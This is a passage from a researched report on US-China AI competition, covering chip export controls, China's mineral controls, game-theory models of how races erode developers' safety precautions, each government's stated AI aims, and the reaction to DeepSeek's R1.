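| TrendForce, June 2026 | the same, plus chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves | 66% | 79% in 2026 |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | high-end AI chips | – | nearly 90% in 2026 |

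The 2025 figure changes by 20 percentage points depending on whether internet companies' own chips are counted as a separate group. It also depends on which market is measured, because Nvidia could still sell some weaker chips in China in 2026 but hardly any powerful ones. Forecasts also depend on whether H200s arrive, which TrendForce considered highly uncertain in August.

None of these shares measures self-sufficiency, since they also rise when imports fall and can include chips with foreign parts.

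### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had been able to buy Nvidia chips freely after 2022. Epoch AI's figures for the gap between American and Chinese models begin in 2023, after the first controls, so they do not show whether the gap grew when the controls began. The fairly steady gap of about seven months would fit either explanation: that the controls stopped China from catching up, or that they did little and American companies stayed ahead for other reasons. One obvious possibility is money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese laboratories pay only about an eighth of American salaries, according to Qian.

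Chinese developers would probably have built better models with the chips that the controls kept from them. But the shortage also gave them more reason to find efficient methods, which partly make up for the missing chips. The controls had many gaps for much of the period, so their results are weak evidence of what strict controls could do.

Even a wider gap in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and to American models' answers at the same time. Comparing companies might help a little. If chips matter most, developers without stockpiles, such as Moonshot, should fall behind before Alibaba does. But smaller developers may also depend more on distillation, so the comparison would not settle the question.

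### Beijing's block on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has deliberately worsened its companies' chip shortage. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in 2025, and later did much the same with the H200, though not consistently. At one point it approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could have brought in more than 400,000 chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. By December 2026 it was in effect blocking imports to make companies use domestic chips, the Hindustan Times reports.

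This choice deprives Chinese companies of a lot of compute, since those 400,000 chips would have provided almost half as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026. Beijing seems willing to accept somewhat weaker models for now if that gives Chinese chipmakers a secure market and leaves Washington with less power to cut off supplies later. The loss mattered less while Chinese companies could rent better chips in Malaysia. If the November rule closes that route, the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong will become more tempting.

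Beijing's decision also weakens part of Huang's argument, because Washington could drop its controls without Nvidia regaining its old market. Huang could reply that Beijing would not be protecting Huawei so strictly if the United States had not shown it was prepared to cut China off. That may be true, in which case some effects of the controls would remain even if Washington removed them.

### Minerals and the trade truce

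China also restricts exports of minerals that foreign industries need. In December 2024, shortly after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States. Semiconductor and weapons manufacturers use these. Beijing also introduced stricter checks on graphite. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and widened those controls in October.

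China can do this because it dominates the supply. It makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 that The Straits Times cites. The threat is weaker for antimony, since China mines only 36 percent of it.

The mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The tariff truce and a pause on additional rare-earth controls both run until 10 January. But China has not dismantled its controls. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military.

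The latest extension of the suspension was a surprisingly mild response to the November chip rule. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the agreement between Trump and Xi, and it threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse. Xi has reasons to keep things calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times, and Beijing wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure goes further.

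### Can the controls still work as a bargaining lever?

Washington can bargain with an export control only if Beijing wants the restricted technology and Washington is willing to allow access to it. Permission to buy H200s gave Washington little leverage because Beijing did not let companies buy them. Beijing does seem to want rented Blackwell chips and chipmaking tools. But if Washington believes these would help China build dangerous AI systems, it cannot trade them for minerals without defeating the purpose of the controls. The bills before Congress would also make such a trade harder.

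China's leverage over minerals has a similar weakness. Each time Beijing threatens to withhold them, other countries have more reason to open their own mines and refineries, just as the chip controls give China more reason to build its own chip industry. Mines and refineries take years to open, and until then the threat remains serious. It did not stop Washington from announcing the November rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It may have discouraged harsher measures, but there is no direct evidence of that.

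Chinese and US controls now seem more useful for limiting the other side's next move than for winning concessions. This mutual restraint depends on each government judging correctly how much the other will tolerate, and Washington has already announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Beijing's suspension of its mineral ban ends on 27 January, three weeks before the November rule applies to existing data centres. Unless Beijing briefly extends the suspension again, it will have to decide whether to retaliate before it knows how much compute its companies have lost.

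## When competition becomes a race

US chip controls and Chinese mineral controls are partly responses to each other, and each government plans its next measure around what it expects the other to do. Competition can become a race when each side moves faster or takes more risk because it expects the other to do the same. Such a race can happen without a finish line, and it can result from the two sides misjudging each other.

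### Markets, finish lines and arms races

People call several different situations a race, and the differences affect what would slow it down.

| Situation | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market competition | Customers can choose between sellers, and the second-best seller still earns something | Huawei and Cambricon selling AI chips in China |
| Technology race with a finish line | The first to reach a goal gains far more than the second, and extra effort can change who is first | The first atomic bomb |
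| Arms race | Rival states build up military power in response to each other | American and Soviet missiles around 1960 |
| Security dilemma | No higher authority protects states, and what makes one safer makes another less safe | A missile shield that also weakens a rival's ability to deter an attack |

Competition becomes a race when there is a finish line, after which the loser can't recover the way a company can win back a year's lost sales with a better product. In AI, the finish line is usually said to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far better at it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". The paper also accepts that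 superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, in which case there may be no clear finish line.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes quantitative arms races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they try to be first with a new technology. The main danger of a quantitative race is war. A qualitative race adds the danger that someone will use the technology too early and it will cause a disaster.

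A security dilemma is a possible cause of an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis showed how states that are content with the status quo can still end up in conflict, because each one's precautions look threatening to the other. The dilemma is weaker when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. A model that finds flaws in a web browser can help repair them or exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. But if one state wants to dominate the other, its rival's fear is justified, and reassurance will not help.

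### Is there an arms race in military AI?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for military AI. Armed forces in an arms race would be expected to spend heavily to keep up with each other, but AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US Department of Defense's budget, as he pointed out in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed forces can reorganise to use the technology well.

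One percent of the defence budget is very little by the standards of earlier races. If the budget is about 3 percent of GDP, that share is 0.03 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, cost 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) warns that military AI could speed up warfare and that people could lose control of it. He also worries that countries will cut corners on testing because they believe they are in an arms race. His earlier article for Foreign Affairs, excerpted by CNAS (2019), calls this belief a greater danger to each country than falling behind. If the belief does make both sides hurry, they are racing in the sense used here, even though their military budgets don't show it.

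Scharre's budget figure is good evidence that armed forces are not rushing to buy AI. It is much weaker evidence against a race to AGI, because companies pay for most AI development and an army can adopt a finished commercial model. TIME reports that Scharre is concerned an arms race could still develop if countries fail to coordinate through regulation or treaties.

### Two games that need different remedies

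Game theory represents such situations with payoff tables. Suppose that two sides, A and B, each choose between taking care and racing. The numbers below are invented scores, with A's score first, and higher is better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by taking care. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and so does B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both taking care. Proof that B will take care does not help, because A would still get more by racing.

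The remedy is to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make care the better choice in every case, provided that someone can detect racing and impose the penalty. Repetition can also favor care. If each side threatens to race forever once the other has raced, both do best by taking care as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. This threat is much weaker when one side can win a decisive advantage, because the winner would have little to fear from retaliation.

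The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau that Jervis uses to explain why states fail to cooperate. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but a hunter who doubts the others may leave to catch a hare. In the version below, the only change from the prisoner's dilemma is that racing alone scores 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it makes a disaster more likely.

| | B takes care | B races |
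|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to take care if B does, and races only if B races. If p is the probability that B takes care, A does better by taking care when

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means when p is more than one half. Here assurance about the other side is enough, and nobody has to threaten penalties. Insurance against being wrong also helps. If A could protect itself so that being the only careful side scored 0.5 instead of 0, it would take care whenever p was above one third.

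Public statements by AI companies do not settle which game they are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who spoke in January 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer everyone to slow down. This fits both games, because in both tables everyone slowing down (3) is better than everyone racing (1). The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that the others had stopped, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer to addressing that. Asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he said "I think so". That answer fits a stag hunt, but it did not commit him to pausing.

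### How a small lead reduces safety

The tables allow only two choices, but a developer can vary how many precautions it takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

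The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its payoff from winning this way is therefore almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal:

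s − Δ = s(1 − e)

s = Δ ÷ e

Any higher, and the laggard would overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. The laggard's expected payoff would be about 0.3 if it overtook the leader and also 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) if it let the leader win. The laggard never wins the race, but its willingness to overtake keeps the leader from being more careful.

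The numbers in the next table are illustrations, not estimates of any real lead or risk. Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams know the true lead, so the row where the leader is mistaken about the lead extends their model.

| Case | Lead the leader believes it has | True lead | Enmity | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
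| Leader underestimates its lead | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Export controls raise both lead and enmity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The mistaken leader doubles the risk for no benefit, since it would have won with three times as much safety. If the leader makes the opposite mistake and thinks it is ahead by 0.5, it chooses complete safety. The laggard can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, which makes the risk of disaster slightly more than 30 percent. That risk is lower than at the starting point, but the leader has lost, and its expected payoff falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. A government that cares more about losing than about a disaster therefore has a reason to assume that its rival is close behind.

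Export controls reduce the risk in this model only if they raise the lead by a larger proportion than they raise enmity. Raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 increases it by a third, so enmity would have to stay below 0.67 for the controls to help.

The model measures a lead by how much safety the laggard would have to give up to close it. The real gap between American and Chinese AI, whether given as six to eight months or as sixteen times as much compute, has no known value in those units, so it can't simply be put into the formula.

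### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about each other, or even about themselves. They compared three situations, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
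|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning and cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it knows only its own capability, it takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know everything, the danger arises whenever their capabilities are close, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is therefore worse than private knowledge in the first row, but better in the second, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

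This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, the probability that the first side wins is

exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is how decisive the race is. With m = 0, the winner is random. As m grows, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues and gives the same formula for the leader's safety. In their main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that point, a side whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because a side that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

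It is hard to say how decisive a race to AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology extends an existing one, and uncertain when researchers still have to find out what works. If developers can reach AGI by training larger versions of today's models, small advantages in compute could decide the winner. If they need a new idea, a smaller laboratory might find it first.

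The paper illustrates its results with Cold War history. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, hoping that the United States would back down. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Washington responded by rapidly building its own. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. By 1965, the United States had over 1,000. A public demonstration can also start a race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Washington gave new priority to Vanguard, its own delayed satellite project. A separate Army project launched the first American satellite in January 1958.

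The missile case is good evidence that a leader can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence for this model, since the United States was largely building more of a weapon it already had, which the researchers treat as a different kind of race. They also chose the cases to illustrate their results, so the cases do not test those results.

### Where the model does not fit AI

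The model of Armstrong and colleagues has one prize and one winner, but AI has had neither so far. Chinese developers have continued to release useful AI models while trailing American ones, and customers pay for several at once. Lower enmity in the race model can represent a smaller prize, because the loser then gives up less, but the model cannot represent a disaster caused by the loser's AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the race became more dangerous, since each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the version where neither side knows its capability, with an enmity of 0.9 and both sides' precautions counting equally, each side takes 45 percent fewer precautions than when only the winner's matter.

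The model also assumes that safety only slows developers down, although some precautions make a product better. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only three quarters of a unit, the formula would become Δ ÷ (0.75e), and the safety level in the starting example would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The objection applies well to everyday reliability, because customers notice when a system fails, but poorly to precautions against a rare disaster, which no customer can check before buying.

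The model also treats each competitor as a single actor, but a country contains many companies. The formula uses a company's lead over its nearest rival, and for a leading American company that rival is probably another American company. If so, chip controls that hold China back would not give the leader more time for safety. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies makes the industry spend more on speed and less on safety. In that model, companies in a large enough market race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

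A larger lead may not be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. A laggard that dreads losing may use a dangerous technology early because it has no other chance of catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up. If export controls widen the gap and increase hostility, they could therefore make a capable laggard take more risk.

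Real people may not calculate the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers found no difference in how careful players were at 60 and 90 percent, though they had predicted more care at 90.

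In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8, at least when the two players were level and the player replying had previously moved safely. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about a disaster that harms everyone.

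### When the competitors can stop

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, somebody always builds the AI. Fear of disaster still makes the leader more careful, because enmity (e) measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If both sides come to think a disaster would be twice as bad, e falls by half. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 would let a leader with a lead of 0.3 choose complete safety. But two equal teams have no lead, so the model gives them a safety level of zero however bad the disaster would be. Several newer models let the competitors stop or slow down, and their results are more hopeful.

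*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if they race. When the states are closely matched and care more about losing than about disaster, both race. When disaster seems bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. The paper's 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys with widely varying answers. The model still shows that self-interest does not always lead to a race.

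*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster begins when the best AI gets ahead of what that research can make safe. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race, but only 6 percent if they keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace then lowers profit growth by four percentage points, and both companies are better off doing so if racing carries an average disaster risk of more than about 4 percent a year.

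That does not guarantee they will pace. In this model, the companies always race at low risk. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt, and racing stops being stable only at high risk. A government may also find pacing hard to accept, because the leader may have to wait for the laggard to catch up while the laggard keeps going at full speed. The paper is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

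These models also change the conclusion about information. If a company can hide its newest AI for some time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues were concerned with information about how capable a rival is, whereas information about whether the rival has slowed down lets each side make its own restraint depend on the other's. An inspection that confirmed a pause without revealing exactly how capable each side was could make this possible with less of the danger that comes from knowing a rival's capability.

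Even this information does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot restart, and each company suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, faster detection can at first make the race worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping without waiting becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

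## What each side believes about the other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks. American officials could misjudge China's aims as well as its chips. Many of them describe a race to AGI or superintelligence, while the Chinese government's plans are mostly about getting businesses and public services to use AI, and building that AI with chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. But some of China's leading laboratories do want to build AGI, and government plans can change.

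### What Beijing has published

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which direct ministries and local governments to spread AI through industry, research, consumer goods and public administration. The opinions set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. They do not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The national planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed economies by spreading widely.

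The current five-year plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had already called for attention to this kind of AI in April 2023. But Transformer finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

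Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo in April 2025 can be read in more than one way. The House Select Committee on the CCP emphasises his call for hardware and software that China controls completely, and concludes that Beijing wants to strengthen its military and protect itself from foreign pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his warning that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi probably meant both, since a government can fear a technology and still want its own supply of it.

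China's global governance action plan of July 2025 calls for international cooperation on safety, standards and access for poorer countries. It is the weakest evidence among the three documents because Beijing wrote it for foreign governments, and it appeared three days after a much more combative American plan.

Beijing's view of the United States explains much of its interest in self-reliance. In March 2023, five months after the first broad chip controls, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Chinese leaders who did not believe that description would want their own chips even if they never expected AGI. China's spending on Huawei and SMIC is therefore poor evidence that it is racing to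 build superintelligence.

### What the laboratories want

The heads of several Chinese laboratories have stated more ambitious goals than those in the government's documents. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and guessed that it might arrive in two, five or ten years. Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. AGI is also the stated aim of Tang Jie's laboratory, Z.ai.

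Transformer doubts that these ambitions amount to much, because Chinese laboratories spend so little. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But low spending can also mean that a company cannot get what it wants to buy. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but chip bans were. If so, the small budgets reflect the laboratories' present limits and don't show what they would do with more chips.

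Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, think AGI will have to act in the physical world. An American analyst may therefore assume that an institute with AGI in its name is trying to overtake OpenAI when it is actually working on robots.

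The Chinese government seems to want wide use of AI and self-reliance, while keeping AGI open as an option. Chinese laboratories seem to want AGI but to lack the means to pursue it at American scale. The evidence does not show a state-led race to superintelligence, although outsiders might not see one in its early stages.

### How Washington describes the contest

The American government has been much more explicit about racing, but its goal in the race has changed. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, three ideas gained influence in the Biden administration: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

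The Trump administration continued the race but was less interested in AGI. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the plan's claim that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. This goal was closer to Beijing's than the talk of a race suggests. Both governments wanted wide use of AI built on their own technology, and much of their rivalry in 2025 was over customers.

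By late 2026 the official language had changed again. In September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security put "American Super Intelligence Technology" in the title of its announcement on foreign data centres. The words may mean little, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" loosely. But a Chinese official reading the announcement could reasonably conclude that Washington had returned to the Biden administration's view of the race.

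Congress and its witnesses mostly assume there is a race. Feith told senators in June 2026 that it would decide whether AI serves governments that limit their own power or governments that concentrate it. On this view, China can be dangerous without wanting superintelligence, because ordinary AI can already help a state track and coerce individuals. Someone who accepts that argument could agree with the account of Chinese aims above and still want the United States to stay ahead.

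### The case that the race is a fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted this story almost entirely by themselves. He does not deny that the countries compete in trade, chips or military technology. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China follows long-term development goals.

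His argument about the danger goes back to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, and that an actual race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety. Race talk can also create a race. Officials in one country announce that they must win, and treat caution or cooperation as a concession. Officials in the other country read the announcement, see new trade restrictions, and conclude that they need to go faster. Their response then seems to confirm the first country's claim.

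There is some evidence that this happens. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, has written that China had its "Sputnik moment" when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go. In 2017 Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race to China date from that plan. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, and a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. This is only one anecdote, but it describes the step in the argument that is hardest to observe.

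Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted that talk of a race reflected some real changes, including China's 2017 plan. "Fiction" is therefore too strong a word for the whole rivalry. It does fit the claim that Beijing is already pursuing superintelligence for world domination, because the public evidence for that is thin.

#### Capability, secrecy and changing aims

The best reply is that a rival's abilities matter more than its published plans. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would have good reason not to announce it. The early stages might also be hard to detect, because the frontier training run described earlier, with 20,000 H100s for three months, would use only about 1 percent of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to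 recognize the importance of AGI. If he is right, documents from 2025 are weak evidence of Chinese policy in 2028.

In a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) similarly suggested that competition could change once AGI seemed imminent and there no longer seemed to be room for many winners. Official language can also change quickly. In the United States, about 16 months separate the White House's plan to spread American technology from its "super intelligence" announcement.

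China shows some signs of growing secrecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of many of their best models, which is evidence against a secret race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

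The reply is more convincing about China's aims than about how fast China could act on them. Xi could change Chinese policy quickly, but an order from him would not make CXMT's memory work or produce a few thousand new lithography machines. A single training run needs few chips, but overtaking American companies would take many such runs and far more experiments. China would probably need years to build or obtain enough compute for that, and some of the effort would be visible in its factories, power supply and chip purchases. Washington therefore has reason to watch Chinese capacity closely, but it need not assume that a hidden Chinese project is about to win.

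### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors had concluded that a Chinese company could match the best American models for less than $6 million, and that developers would therefore need fewer expensive chips.

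The $6 million figure did not even refer to R1. It came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model on which R1 builds:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

This figure was a hypothetical rental price for the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips used in V3's final training. DeepSeek said explicitly that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would have been about $60 million if each cost $30,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which also excluded the cost of developing the method.

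Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, perhaps five times as much as DeepSeek's V3, which was trained nine to twelve months later. He also guessed that the cost of reaching a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, which would explain most of the difference. Amodei was arguing for export controls and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but comparing two training runs is better than the popular comparison of one Chinese training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

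V3 and its cost figure had been public since late December, a month before the shares fell. R1 was a real advance and showed that the gap in reasoning models was small, but investors panicked over old information that they had only just noticed and partly misunderstood.

People used the release of DeepSeek's R1 to support opposite policies. Sacks cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 showed that the competition was close, but not that the order had slowed anyone down. The House committee concluded that DeepSeek had copied abilities from American models and trained on restricted Nvidia chips, findings that supported tighter export controls. Opponents of the controls took R1 as evidence that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

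### From confidence to alarm in 2026

Chinese views of the gap also changed quickly in 2026. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times. The claim was plausible, since the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind.

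In November, after the United States restricted foreign data centres, the investor Bob Chen described Chinese developers as worried, though not yet depressed. His post on the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI has since disappeared from the internet. Chen told AFP that the new rule and American companies' efforts against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Straits Times reports. A Shanghai investor feared that engineers would change jobs or leave the country to get access to compute.

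China's actual capacity had hardly changed by then. Existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February 2027, and no new test had shown Chinese models falling further behind. But the expected supply of chips and of answers from American models had changed. Both views could therefore be correct, because Chinese developers may have been close behind in June and may still fall further behind in 2027.

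The change in mood may also look larger than it was, because different people were speaking. Tang runs a company that needs investors to believe in it, while Chen is an investor with less reason to defend any one laboratory. An American official would have assumed a very small lead after relying on Tang's remark in June, and a growing one after reading Chen in November. Independent model tests and chip counts are a better guide than either person's remarks.

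### Who gains from each picture

Many of the people who describe China's AI also gain from how others see it.

| Who | Helpful picture of China | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| American AI developers | Close behind and racing | Lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres |
| Military suppliers | Ahead in military uses, or spending more | Pentagon contracts |
| Nvidia | Able to replace American chips | Permission to sell in China |
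| Advocates of export controls | Dangerous, but dependent on foreign technology | Stricter controls |
| Chinese chipmakers | Under attack from Washington | A protected home market |
| The Chinese government | Peaceful and focused on economic uses | Fewer foreign controls, more influence on global rules |

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer. In its comments on the 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules on training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take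 the lead. Lobbyists made the same argument for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Lawfare.

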